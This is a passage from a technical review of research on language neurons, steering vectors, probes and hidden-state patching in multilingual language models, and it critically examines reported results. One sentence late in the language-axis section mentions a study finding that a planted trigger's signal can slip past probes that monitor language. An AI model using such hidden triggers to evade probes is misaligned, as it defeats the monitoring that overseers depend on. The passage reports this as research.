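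The starting scores make some of these gains hard to interpret. Random guessing on XNLI scores 33%. Mistral-Nemo scored between 33% and 35% in every language, so it had shown almost no ability for the intervention to improve. Llama scored 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu. A score that far below chance usually means the model often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. Raising the activations of almost any language's neurons then improved both scores. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that some neurons serve several purposes, but the intervention may just have made the model more likely to answer in the required format.

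### The next most likely language

The same team put 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and silenced the neurons of one major language after another. Silencing the English neurons shifted a few answers to Spanish, French or Russian. Silencing the French neurons too shifted the answers mainly to Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. After the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons were also silenced, the model switched to Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Adding the German, Russian and Arabic neurons switched it to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French remained throughout. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

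The researchers describe this as an internal "fallback" mechanism, but the model's final softmax alone could produce it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting its answer in English, 5% in Spanish, 3% in French and 2% in Russian. If an intervention removes English, the other probabilities rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. The jump from French to Russian also makes sense, since French and Spanish share neurons and silencing one language's neurons weakens the other.

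The team "silenced" the neurons by setting them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, because setting them to zero did not have the desired effect. These values replace the output of SiLU, which never falls below about −0.28, so the neurons could never reach them on their own. A negative value also reverses what a normally active neuron adds to the hidden state, so the intervention subtracted an English signal instead of just removing it. The experiment shows that changing these neurons can make a model stop using English, but not that the model normally depends on them to produce English.

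### Right language, wrong answer

A program that identifies languages can label a text as Swahili even if the text makes no sense. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) therefore scores language and content separately. It has 70 open questions in each of 32 languages, to be answered in each of the other languages. The language score is the share of answers in the requested language. For the content score, a language model grades each answer's relevance and coherence, regardless of its language.

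Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LAPE's neurons averaged 80% on both scores, but the two scores differed in some languages. The table compares this steering with an English instruction to answer in the given language.

| Model and target language | Neurons: right language | Neurons: relevance | Instruction: right language | Instruction: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, French | 96.6% | 96.4% | 51.3% | 95.5% |
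| Llama, Kazakh | 71.4% | 17.9% | 75.2% | 55.3% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, French | 100.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, Thai | 100.0% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 73.3% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, Swahili | 99.5% | 14.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |

Increasing the activation of Aya's Swahili neurons produced text that was classified as Swahili almost every time, but the answers were mostly useless. Swahili is not among the 23 languages that Aya supports, and the grading model may also read it poorly. However, the same grader scored Aya's answers more than three times higher for relevance when Aya was simply instructed to use Swahili, so the model can write better Swahili than this intervention produced. A smaller increase might do less harm, but the result shows that changing neurons can control the language of the text almost completely while losing much of the content.

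Across all 32 languages, changing the chosen neurons in Llama scored 80.1 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 67.7 for the instruction. That comparison looks unreliable because Llama, when told to respond in English, did so only 3.7% of the time, barely more than the 3.1% it would reach by always using the question's language. Aya followed the instruction much better, and in that model the instruction scored 90.2, compared with 84.2 for the neurons.

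### Gains and side effects of amplification

Researchers can also raise the activation of a language's neurons above its usual level. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, did this in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families, across 18 languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence in a language, then fixed the neuron at the highest of these averages.

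They report that this steered the three smaller models towards the target language in 92% of cases on average. The figure does not mean that 92% of the output was in that language. The team gave the model the start of a factual statement in one language and compared the probabilities of the same answer in two languages:

$$\delta = \log p(\text{target answer}) - \log p(\text{source answer})$$

Any rise in δ counted as a success, even if an answer's probability rose only from one in a million to two in a million. Zeroing neurons could also count as a success. Zeroing the French neurons of the smallest Qwen model on Indonesian text moved δ towards French in 85% of cases. French neurons often have negative activations on other languages, so setting them to zero may raise their activations, and it may also damage the Indonesian answer.

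The translation results are more informative. The table gives BLEU scores for SeaLLMs-v3-7B's translations from English, with and without the target language named in the prompt.

| Target | Named, no push | Named, push | Not named, no push | Not named, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Haitian Creole | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
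| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

When no target language was named, pushing the neurons raised the French translation score from almost nothing to 25.0. Naming French without pushing the neurons gave 30.5, and doing both did not improve on that. The push provided roughly the same information as the word "French". With the neurons pushed, the model's translations into Swahili and Haitian Creole were poor.

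Pushing the neurons for the test's own language had little effect on knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across three benchmarks and six models, although individual languages gained up to 10%. Pushing another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, by an average of 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to, and 1.4 to 6.0 points on XCOPA, which tests cause and effect. Either the neurons influence more than the choice of output language, or a push of this size disturbs processes that do not normally depend on them.

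The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In the 26-layer Gemma model, steering neurons in layer 19 changed the answers most, while steering those in the middle layers often had no effect. This fits the expectation in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) that steering works best in later layers, where output languages are most distinct.

### Training the neurons instead of pushing them

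If a language's neurons stored a model's skill in that language, training them might be an efficient way to improve it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo. They trained the models on English examples of a task and tested them on XNLI in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and on XQuAD in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. Within the feed-forward layers, they updated only the neurons of English, of the target language or of both. They also set the activations of the target language's neurons during the test to zero, their average, or their 10th or 90th percentile.

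The table gives XNLI accuracy for Llama 3.1 with neurons chosen by LAPE. The second column gives the best result from the four changes made during the test.

| Language | No intervention | Best change during the test | English neurons trained | Target neurons trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.8% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
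| Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

Outside XQuAD, no intervention raised scores by even half a point. XQuAD scores varied much more but did not improve consistently. In Llama, setting the Chinese neurons selected by LAPE to their average value cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. Doing the same to a largely different set of neurons, chosen by another method, raised it to 61%.

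This negative result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about where language skill lies than the title would lead one to expect. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the part of the model that outputs the answer. These parts probably learned the task by themselves, since training random neurons worked equally well. All the training examples were also in English, so they contained no Hindi to learn. Hindi neurons are mostly inactive on English text, which left training little to adjust. The experiment shows that task skill does not pass into Hindi through Hindi neurons, but it did not test whether those neurons could learn more Hindi.

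The models' starting scores also help explain the disagreement with *Language Arithmetics*. The Llama 3.1 that Mondal's team intervened in had already been trained on XNLI and scored 70.0% in Urdu, while the one Gurgurov's team used had no such training and scored 13%. An intervention that mainly helps a model give a valid answer could raise a score of 13% considerably but would do little for a score of 70%.

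*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result from training only the weights attached to language neurons, using text in the target language. Averaged over 12 languages, this improved Llama-3.1-8B more than training the whole model, all its feed-forward layers or a random subset of neurons, and it preserved the model's general abilities. The advantage over random neurons is evidence that language neurons are a good place to add language skill, but the model's existing skill may lie elsewhere. Hase and colleagues similarly could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be located.

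### What alignment training changes

Another approach is to improve a model's language abilities through ordinary training and then examine how its neurons have changed. Zhang and colleagues used alignment training, which brings a model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones. For example, the model writes several answers to a question in Chinese. A translation program scores how well each one matches the English answer, and training makes the better-matching answers more likely.

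The team trained a Mistral-based mathematics model on Chinese and German only. Its average accuracy on word problems in ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy also rose in languages it was not trained on, from 56.8% to 69.2% in French and from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili. A second copy trained on Swahili and Thai instead reached the same 59.2% in Swahili, so training directly on Swahili gave no extra benefit.

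Neurons shared by several languages became more common, while neurons specific to one became slightly rarer:

| Languages | Specific to one language | Shared by some languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and German (trained) | −37 | +232 |
| Other languages | −36 | +205 |

These are average changes per language. Before training, a non-English language had about 613 specific neurons and 2,006 shared ones, so the specific neurons fell by roughly 6% and the shared ones rose by roughly 10–12%. The number of general neurons, which are active in all ten languages, also increased. The sets of specific neurons before and after training had an overlap of 95.6%.

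The model lost a few language-specific neurons as it got better at mathematics in that language, whereas one would expect it to gain them if they were the main store of the language. The researchers suggest that the new shared neurons explain why performance in untrained languages improved. This is plausible but untested, and the change in neuron counts may not have caused the gain. An answer also counts as correct in their tests only if both the number and the language are right, so part of the gain may come from keeping to the right language.

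### Separating the switch from the store

The strongest evidence that these neurons act as a switch comes from an intervention in which Kojima's team held 2,000 neurons at fixed values for every word the model wrote. A constant value cannot help the model choose between *chat* ("cat") and *chien* ("dog"). Yet with its French neurons fixed, the small XGLM model wrote "Il serait dommage de réécrire l'histoire" ("It would be a shame to rewrite history"). The choice and order of the words must have come from units that could still respond to the context. The argument is weaker for Llama models, where the fixed gate value is multiplied by a second number that still changes from word to word.

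The same neurons may well do more when they are not held fixed. They could signal French and also contribute to particular French words, in which case they would both select the language and store part of the model's knowledge of it. Steering cannot rule this out. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) separates the related question of which neurons respond preferentially to a language from the question of what makes a model start in that language by default, before the content of the answer limits its choices.

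Ablation could distinguish the two roles if researchers split the loss into parts. Ignoring tokens that several languages share, the probability of the next French word is

$$p(\text{word}) = p(\text{French}) \times p(\text{word} \mid \text{French})$$

The first factor is the total probability that the model gives to French words, and the second is the share of it that goes to the correct word. Suppose they are 0.98 and 0.20 in the intact model, and that switching off the French neurons lowers the first to 0.50 but leaves the second unchanged. The loss then rises by ln(0.98/0.50) = 0.67, which nearly doubles perplexity, although the model still chooses among French words as well as before. If the neurons stored knowledge of French, the second factor would fall. The ablation studies report only the combined loss, so a large rise could come from a fall in either factor.

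## Language as a direction in the hidden state

The hidden state combines the language signals from every component of the model, including neurons whose preferences are too weak for LAPE to select. Studying it can show whether the signal lies along one direction, which layers it appears in, and how altering it changes the output, but not how many neurons produced it.

### Reading the language with a probe

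Much of the early work used encoder models such as multilingual BERT. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers compared these models' vectors for translated sentences, trained probes on them, and found that languages share much of their representation. The vectors also keep some information about which language the text is in. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained language probes on two encoder models and on newer models that generate text in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. In both types, the language was harder to identify from the middle layers than from the last ones.

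Riemenschneider and Frank also followed this pattern through the training of BLOOM-560M. They trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's language from the hidden state of one randomly chosen token. After 1,000 training steps, the probe was accurate in every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to about its earlier level. Ambiguous tokens can't explain the drop, because the probe was accurate on the same kind of tokens earlier in training. They suggest that limited capacity leads a model to replace separate representations of each language with shared ones. The last layers still need language identity to predict the next word.

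*CLaS-Bench* reports probe accuracy above 99% from layer 14 onward in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That task is easier, since each probe only has to separate one language from the rest.

### A good direction for reading can be a bad one for steering

A probe's weights form a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can add that direction while the model runs and see whether the output language changes. *CLaS-Bench* tested this method and three other ways of finding a direction. The table gives the benchmark's combined score, on which LAPE's neurons reached 80.1.

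| Direction added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| Target language's average state minus the source language's | 84.5 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Linear discriminant (difference of averages, corrected for spread) | 23.6 |
| Main directions of variation within the target language | 15.1 |

The difference of averages, the simplest method, performed best. The benchmark paper suggests that the probe and the discriminant fit peculiarities of their training data, but there is also a geometric reason. Suppose two languages differ on average by 4 on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 4, and by 0.4 on a second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate separates the languages much better, because its gap is four standard deviations wide and the first's is only one. If the coordinates vary independently, the discriminant divides each gap by the variance,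 giving weights of 4/16 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.01 = 40. A push of length 4 in that direction moves the second coordinate by ten times its normal gap and hardly changes the first. Adding the difference of averages moves the coordinates by 4 and 0.4, which turns an average state of one language into an average state of the other.

The low score in the last row has a different cause. For that method, the researchers subtracted the target language's average before looking for the main directions of variation. This removed most of what sets the language apart and left variation among texts in that language, such as topic and style.

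### Subtracting what all languages have in common

An average over French text also reflects what the text is about. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, remove this shared content with FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. In each layer, they average the hidden states of all tokens in language *l*, leaving out the marker at the start of each text. This gives $v_l$. They then average over the set of languages *L* and subtract:

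$$c = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} v_l, \qquad r_l = v_l - c$$

Because the sentences are translations of each other, *c* should contain their shared content and $r_l$ what is particular to the language. To move an answer from one language to another, ReCoVeR adds a vector of fixed length α in every layer:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{target} - r_{source}}{\lVert r_{target} - r_{source} \rVert}$$

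The shared average cancels in this formula, since $r_{target} - r_{source} = v_{target} - v_{source}$, leaving the plain difference of averages that did best in *CLaS-Bench*. Subtracting the shared average matters when the prompt and the answer are in the same language, because ReCoVeR then adds $r_l$ alone. The choice of languages in the shared average also matters in that case, because if most were European, the vector for Chinese would partly represent "not European".

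When an English prompt asked for an answer in one of 14 other languages, the share of lines in the right language was:

| Model | No change | Language neurons | ReCoVeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 91.0% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 92.3% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 81.8% | 75.3% | 94.5% |

For the middle column, Sterz's team used the neuron method of Kojima and colleagues. The whole vector beat it in all three models.

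The effect was larger when the prompt was not in English. Llama 3.1 answered in the requested language only 33.1% of the time, and ReCoVeR raised this to 93.7%. Correct answers rose much less, from 16.6% to 25.4%, although an answer counted as correct only if it was in the right language. The share of right-language answers that were correct therefore fell from roughly half to about a quarter. This may be because the answers that ReCoVeR moved into the right language were to harder questions. But a version with an additional trained correction reached 40.6% correct at about the same language accuracy, so the plain vector probably lowers answer quality somewhat. On multiple-choice questions that needed only a letter as the answer, it changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

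Sterz and colleagues also left out one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5. Omitting layers 1 and 2 caused the biggest losses, followed by layers 22 to 27. This matches the weaker language signal that probes find in the middle of BLOOM, but the losses don't depend only on where the signal lies. A vector added early passes through more of the network, so it has more chances to affect the result.

### Related languages have similar vectors

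In *CLaS-Bench*, the vectors for Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages cluster by family. Sterz and colleagues found that Llama's vector for Japanese lies near the one for Chinese, which belongs to a different family but shares many characters with Japanese.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested whether one language's vector can replace another's. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked mathematics examples in English, followed by a question in another language, and added a vector that pointed from English towards that language. For each question language, all the vectors had the same length.

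| Vector added | Average accuracy, 12 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The question's own language | 65.9% |
| The most similar other language | 63.6% |
| The least similar other language | 62.1% |
| Random direction | 62.4% |

A similar language's vector gave about half the gain, while a distant language's vector gave no more than a random vector. Judging from the scores, each language had about 84 questions, so the 2.3-point difference between a language's own vector and its neighbour's is only about 23 questions out of a thousand. But the ordering is consistent with the clusters and with the many neurons that LAPE assigns to two related languages, so a "Spanish direction" is probably in part a direction for Romance languages in general.

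### Exchanging whole hidden states

Averages can show that language and meaning vary separately across many texts. To show that the model handles them separately while it works on one word, Dumas and colleagues moved complete hidden states between prompts. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. Another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded which word the model then predicted:

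| Layer of the exchange | Predicted word |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

Around layers 12 to 16, the transplanted state already encoded Italian as the output language but not yet the concept of a book, so the model produced *limone* ("lemon"), the correct answer to neither prompt. The pattern held across 200 pairs of prompts.

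This order could still fit a model that stores "book in German" and "book in French" as unrelated vectors and has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test this, the researchers averaged the states for one concept over prompts in several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, the average over *k* prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_{l_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{l_i}$$

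Averaging the hidden states for one concept across several languages preserves the concept $z_C$ and blurs only the languages. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should not represent the concept clearly. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, an earlier version of the study. They averaged the states for source words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Llama 2 still produced the right Chinese word, with a higher probability than when the state came from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain.

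These were all single-word translations, and the order of language and concept may depend on the task. Dumas's team mention that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. Exchanging all 4,096 coordinates also can't show how few would have been enough.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the failing prompt with the state from the successful translation of the same sentence, the state from a different sentence, or the average state over all successful translations. In a fourth test, they kept the original state and added a fixed vector, the difference between the average successful and failing states.

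In Gemma 3 (4B), all four changes had nearly the same effect at layer 16 in the successful switching direction, which was into English. Overlap with the English reference translation rose by 28.5 points with the state from the same sentence, 28.5 with the state from a different sentence, 31.8 with the average state and 29.4 with the fixed vector. Adding a single vector thus switched the model to English about as well as replacing the whole state. At layer 17, the state from the same sentence had a larger effect than the other changes, so content became available just after language. In Llama-3.1-8B, these two steps came at layers 13 and 14, after a more gradual rise.

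Switching the output to languages other than English was much harder. In Gemma, exchanging the last token's state turned Khmer output into Chinese in at most 44% of cases, Norwegian into Swedish in 12% and Ukrainian into Russian in 8%, mostly from around layer 24. In Dumas's test, Italian replaced Chinese by layer 12, but the difference may come from the length of the output tested. Dumas's team looked only at the next word, while Qian and Scherrer let the model write a full sentence. With each new word, the model can draw again on the unchanged parts of the prompt, including the examples in the original language. The switch to English worked despite this, which suggests that English is a language the model slips into easily as well as a direction in the hidden state.

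### Srivastav's language axis

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) examines whether a single direction can control the output language across many models. The study covers about 1.32 million generated texts from seven models: Qwen 3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Granite-4.1-8B. The language pairs are English–Chinese, English–Spanish and Chinese–Spanish.

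To find the axis for a pair, Srivastav ran 10,000 or 20,000 translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents through the model and kept the hidden state of each sentence's last token. The rest happens separately in every layer:

1. Subtract the average of all the states, μ.
2. Find the 150 perpendicular directions along which the states vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA).
3. For each direction, divide the gap between the two languages' averages by the standard deviation. This is Cohen's *d*, the same measure of separation as in codes A and B.
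4. Keep the direction with the largest *d* and point it towards the target language. Call it *u*, with length 1.

This use of PCA avoids the problem in *CLaS-Bench* because the states come from both languages, so the variation that PCA can find includes the difference between the languages.

The position of a hidden state on the axis is $z = (h-\mu)^\top u$. With equal numbers of sentences in each language, zero lies halfway between them. Srivastav steers by adding a multiple of the average gap Δ between the languages, and ablates by moving the state to zero on the axis while leaving all perpendicular directions alone:

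$$h'_{steer} = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,u, \qquad h'_{ablate} = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top u\big)\,u$$

At α = 1, the shift moves an average English hidden state to an average Chinese one. The study tested values of α up to 30.

For Qwen 3.5-2B, the shares of Chinese characters in the output were:

| | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| No push | almost 0 | 0.890 |
| Push along the language axis | 0.994 | 0.001 |
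| Equal-sized push in a random direction | 0.027 | 0.866 |

The English-to-Chinese push used layer 18 and α = 5. The random push shows that not just any large disturbance changes the language, but it is a fairly weak control. In this model's 2,048-dimensional hidden state, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the language axis and lies mostly along directions in which real hidden states hardly vary. An equal push along one of the other 149 components would be a harder test. In some larger Qwen models, even random pushes moved Chinese output noticeably towards English.

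The Spanish-to-Chinese result is also stronger evidence because the push was the size of the natural gap, not five times as large. At layer 20 with α = 1, Qwen 3.5-2B switched completely to Chinese with little repetition. Steering also achieved complete control in both English–Chinese directions, at some combination of layer and strength, in each of the four larger models that Srivastav tested at every layer, including Llama-3.1-8B.

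Steering sometimes switched the output language only partially. When steered from Spanish to English at layer 14, Qwen began an answer with "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy".

### No single language layer

The layers where steering worked best depended on the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. In Qwen 3.5-2B, English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17–23, English to Spanish in two bands, layers 5–7 and 17–21, and Spanish to English mostly in the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering worked across a broad range of early and middle layers. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes that reliable steering requires a layer that balances the structure shared by all languages with the signals that separate them. That idea allows the best layer to vary, but Srivastav's two bands for English to Spanish would require two such points of balance.

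Moving towards English was easier in all eight comparisons that involved English. The table gives the share of outputs, across all layers and strengths, that reached the target language without heavy repetition.

| Model and pair | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
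| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

The measure for Chinese somewhat favours English because it counts Chinese characters, so a text in Spanish, or in meaningless Latin letters, would count as a successful switch to English. But English–Spanish shows the same asymmetry, and there Srivastav used a language identifier instead. Chinese–Spanish doesn't show it consistently, although a character count would also favour switches out of Chinese there. Most of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from the models' bias towards English rather than the measure.

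### Breakdown in the late layers

Pushing the hidden state strongly along a direction near the end of the network often made the output repetitive or otherwise broken. Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and direction across the full depth of the network, and all of them failed somewhere in the late layers, typically starting about three quarters of the way through. The final layer was clearly the worst in only 12 of the 20, so the problem affects a range of late layers rather than a single one.

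*CLaS-Bench* reports the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where strong steering ruined the text in early layers but did little harm in late ones. The two studies measure steering strength differently, which probably explains the disagreement. *CLaS-Bench* adds a vector of fixed length, which becomes smaller relative to the hidden states in later layers because hidden states grow longer with depth. Srivastav multiplies the gap between the languages by up to 30, and that gap likely grows along with the hidden states.

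Steering can change an answer's meaning even when the output is fluent. Qwen's unsteered Chinese answer to one prompt correctly named Bob Dylan as the winner of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. When the model was steered into English at layer 18, its answer was that Dylan never received the prize. In the best-preserved group of Chinese-to-English outputs, 72% kept their facts intact according to a language model used as a judge, but that group had only 18 examples.

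Srivastav also gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions. Without steering, it answered 92.0% correctly. Moderate steering towards Chinese made it reason in Chinese 98% of the time, but lowered its accuracy to 80.5%. Most of this drop came from answers in an invalid format, and 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Under strong steering, the model produced Chinese every time but gave no valid answers. When asked to use Chinese instead of being steered, it answered 85.5% correctly but reasoned in Chinese only 70.5% of the time.

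### What remains after removing the axis

In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing the axis in early and middle layers while the model processed Chinese left the share of Chinese characters near the normal 0.890, which suggests that the axis does not hold all the language information the model relies on in those layers. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, lowered the share to 0.176.

Part of this difference may come from which tokens the intervention changed. In the steering runs, Srivastav changed only the last token of the prompt and the tokens generated after it. If the ablation runs worked the same way, the earlier Chinese tokens kept their language signal, and attention in later layers could copy it back. After the final layer, no later layer can restore the signal. Srivastav interprets the drop at layer 24 as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this one axis.

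The selection procedure also probably misses some of the signal. PCA captures variation of any kind, so it can spread the difference between two languages across several components, and the method keeps only one. Together, the weaker components it discards could still identify the language, as the 99 weak units did in the mixed code.

Srivastav concludes that the axis is a compact and causally useful part of a broader, possibly distributed representation of language. A model can also switch languages by other routes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from a planted trigger can cross the middle layers at right angles to the usual language direction, where probes still classify the text as English.

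### Steering with 400 coordinates

A single direction can still involve every coordinate, as code B did. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) argues that only a small set of coordinates controls language. The method needs only 50 sentences. In one version, the researchers average a language's hidden states at a middle layer and at the final layer, and keep the 400 coordinates that change most between the two. In the other, they compare the final-layer averages of English and the target language on translated sentences. They then replace the values of those 400 coordinates at one middle layer with scaled-down final-layer averages for the target language.

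The test was the Kojima team's translation task with no target language named. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with the first version of the method. BLEU is calculated only on outputs in the right language.

| Target | 400 coordinates: right language | BLEU | LAPE neurons: right language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.3% | 23.4 | 83.7% | 28.2 |
| German | 97.3% | 19.4 | 72.7% | 21.1 |
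| Chinese | 84.7% | 16.4 | 86.7% | 17.9 |
| Japanese | 76.5% | 9.9 | 20.5% | 14.4 |
| Spanish | 98.7% | 17.3 | 98.0% | 20.8 |
| Average | 91.1% | 18.3 | 72.3% | 21.8 |

The coordinates were better than the neurons at choosing the language but gave worse translations in all five languages. In Chinese and Spanish, both methods succeeded about equally often and the coordinates still scored lower, which suggests that the neurons' higher quality there did not come from succeeding only on easier sentences. When the researchers multiplied accuracy by quality, the coordinates had a small lead, 16.6 to 15.8. However, they searched for the best layer and strength for their own method and ran the neuron methods with the original settings.

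Changing the same coordinates worked at many depths, and at most middle layers at least one intervention strength raised the success rate above 60%. The researchers take this as a sign that language occupies the same coordinates throughout the model. A simpler explanation is that values written into the hidden state tend to persist, so values that favour French at the end will often do so whichever layer they are written into. In that case, the model itself might not use those coordinates for French in its middle layers.

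### Are they just the large coordinates?

Some coordinates of the hidden state have unusually large values regardless of the text. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* ranks coordinates by absolute differences, so it could select some because their values are large rather than because they respond to language.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two extreme coordinates in Llama-2-7B, 1415 and 2533. They reach about 2,600 and −1,500 on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, compared with a magnitude of 0.2 for a typical entry. Their values barely depend on the input. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, while fixing them at their averages did no harm, so they work as constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also describes such values as confined to very few fixed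 coordinates.

The version of the method that compares two layers would probably select both coordinates, unless the researchers left the first token out of the average. Their values shrink in the last few layers, and a drop of about 2,500 on one token, averaged over a sentence of 30 tokens, is still a change of more than 80, far larger than in any ordinary coordinate. Sun's team found ten more coordinates in the same model that are large on many tokens, so the known outliers can explain at most twelve of the 400.

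A milder form of the objection still applies, because ordinary coordinates also differ in size. The overlaps between languages help to judge it. Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 coordinates, and French and Spanish share 152. Two random sets of 400 out of 4,096 would share about 39 (400 × 400/4,096). Even unrelated pairs share many more than that, with Chinese and Japanese each sharing between 88 and 118 coordinates with each of the three European languages. That is roughly the overlap we would expect if each language's 400 were picked at random from a common pool of 1,600 coordinates that are large, or that change a lot before the final layer in any language.

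Such a pool would raise the overlap of every pair about equally, so it can't explain why Chinese and Japanese share nearly twice as many coordinates with each other as with French. Some of the selection must reflect the languages themselves. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's standard deviation, as Srivastav did for principal components, would show how much.

### Is a tenth of the coordinates a few?

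The 400 coordinates are 9.8% of the total in Llama-2-7B, ten times the share of neurons that LAPE selects, so they aren't obviously sparse. If all 4,096 entries of a direction were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the 400 largest would account for about 43% of its squared length. Someone could steer the model with those 400 alone by scaling them up, as with the ten units of code B.

Results with fewer coordinates are better evidence for concentration. In Llama-2-7B, the combined score of accuracy and quality was 13.6 with 50 coordinates, 14.9 with 100 and 15.8 with 400. The top 50 achieved 86% of the 400-coordinate score, whereas the 50 largest entries of a random direction account for only about 10% of its squared length. The two versions of the method share 78% of their coordinates when each selects 50, but only 45% when each selects 400. So a few dozen coordinates seem to matter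 much more than the rest for switching the language. Testing whether the model depends on them would require removing them and also steering with the other 4,046 alone.

Changing only some coordinates can also make the model's answers less accurate. Sterz and colleagues compared ReCoVeR with a method by Yunfan and colleagues that changes only the coordinates a language probe relies on. When Llama 3.1 answered questions in the language of the prompt, it was right 64.4% of the time without steering, 61.3% with the whole ReCoVeR vector and 52.8% with the selected coordinates. Sterz's team believe that a partial change gives the hidden state a combination of values that rarely reaches later layers in training. The weaker translations from the 400 coordinates may have the same cause. Changing a small set of coordinates can be enough to switch the language, but changing the whole vector seems to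 preserve the content better.

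## Language features found by sparse dictionaries

Besides a model's built-in neurons and coordinates, researchers can study features, which they find by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the set of features the network learns is called a sparse dictionary. The training uses no language labels, so researchers check only afterwards whether any features correspond to particular languages.

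### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state *x* from one layer, turns it into a long list of feature activations *f*, and rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. Llama Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, has a version with eight features per coordinate, or about 33,000 features per layer.

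With so many features, the network could rebuild the hidden state in countless ways. Training therefore minimises two quantities together:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

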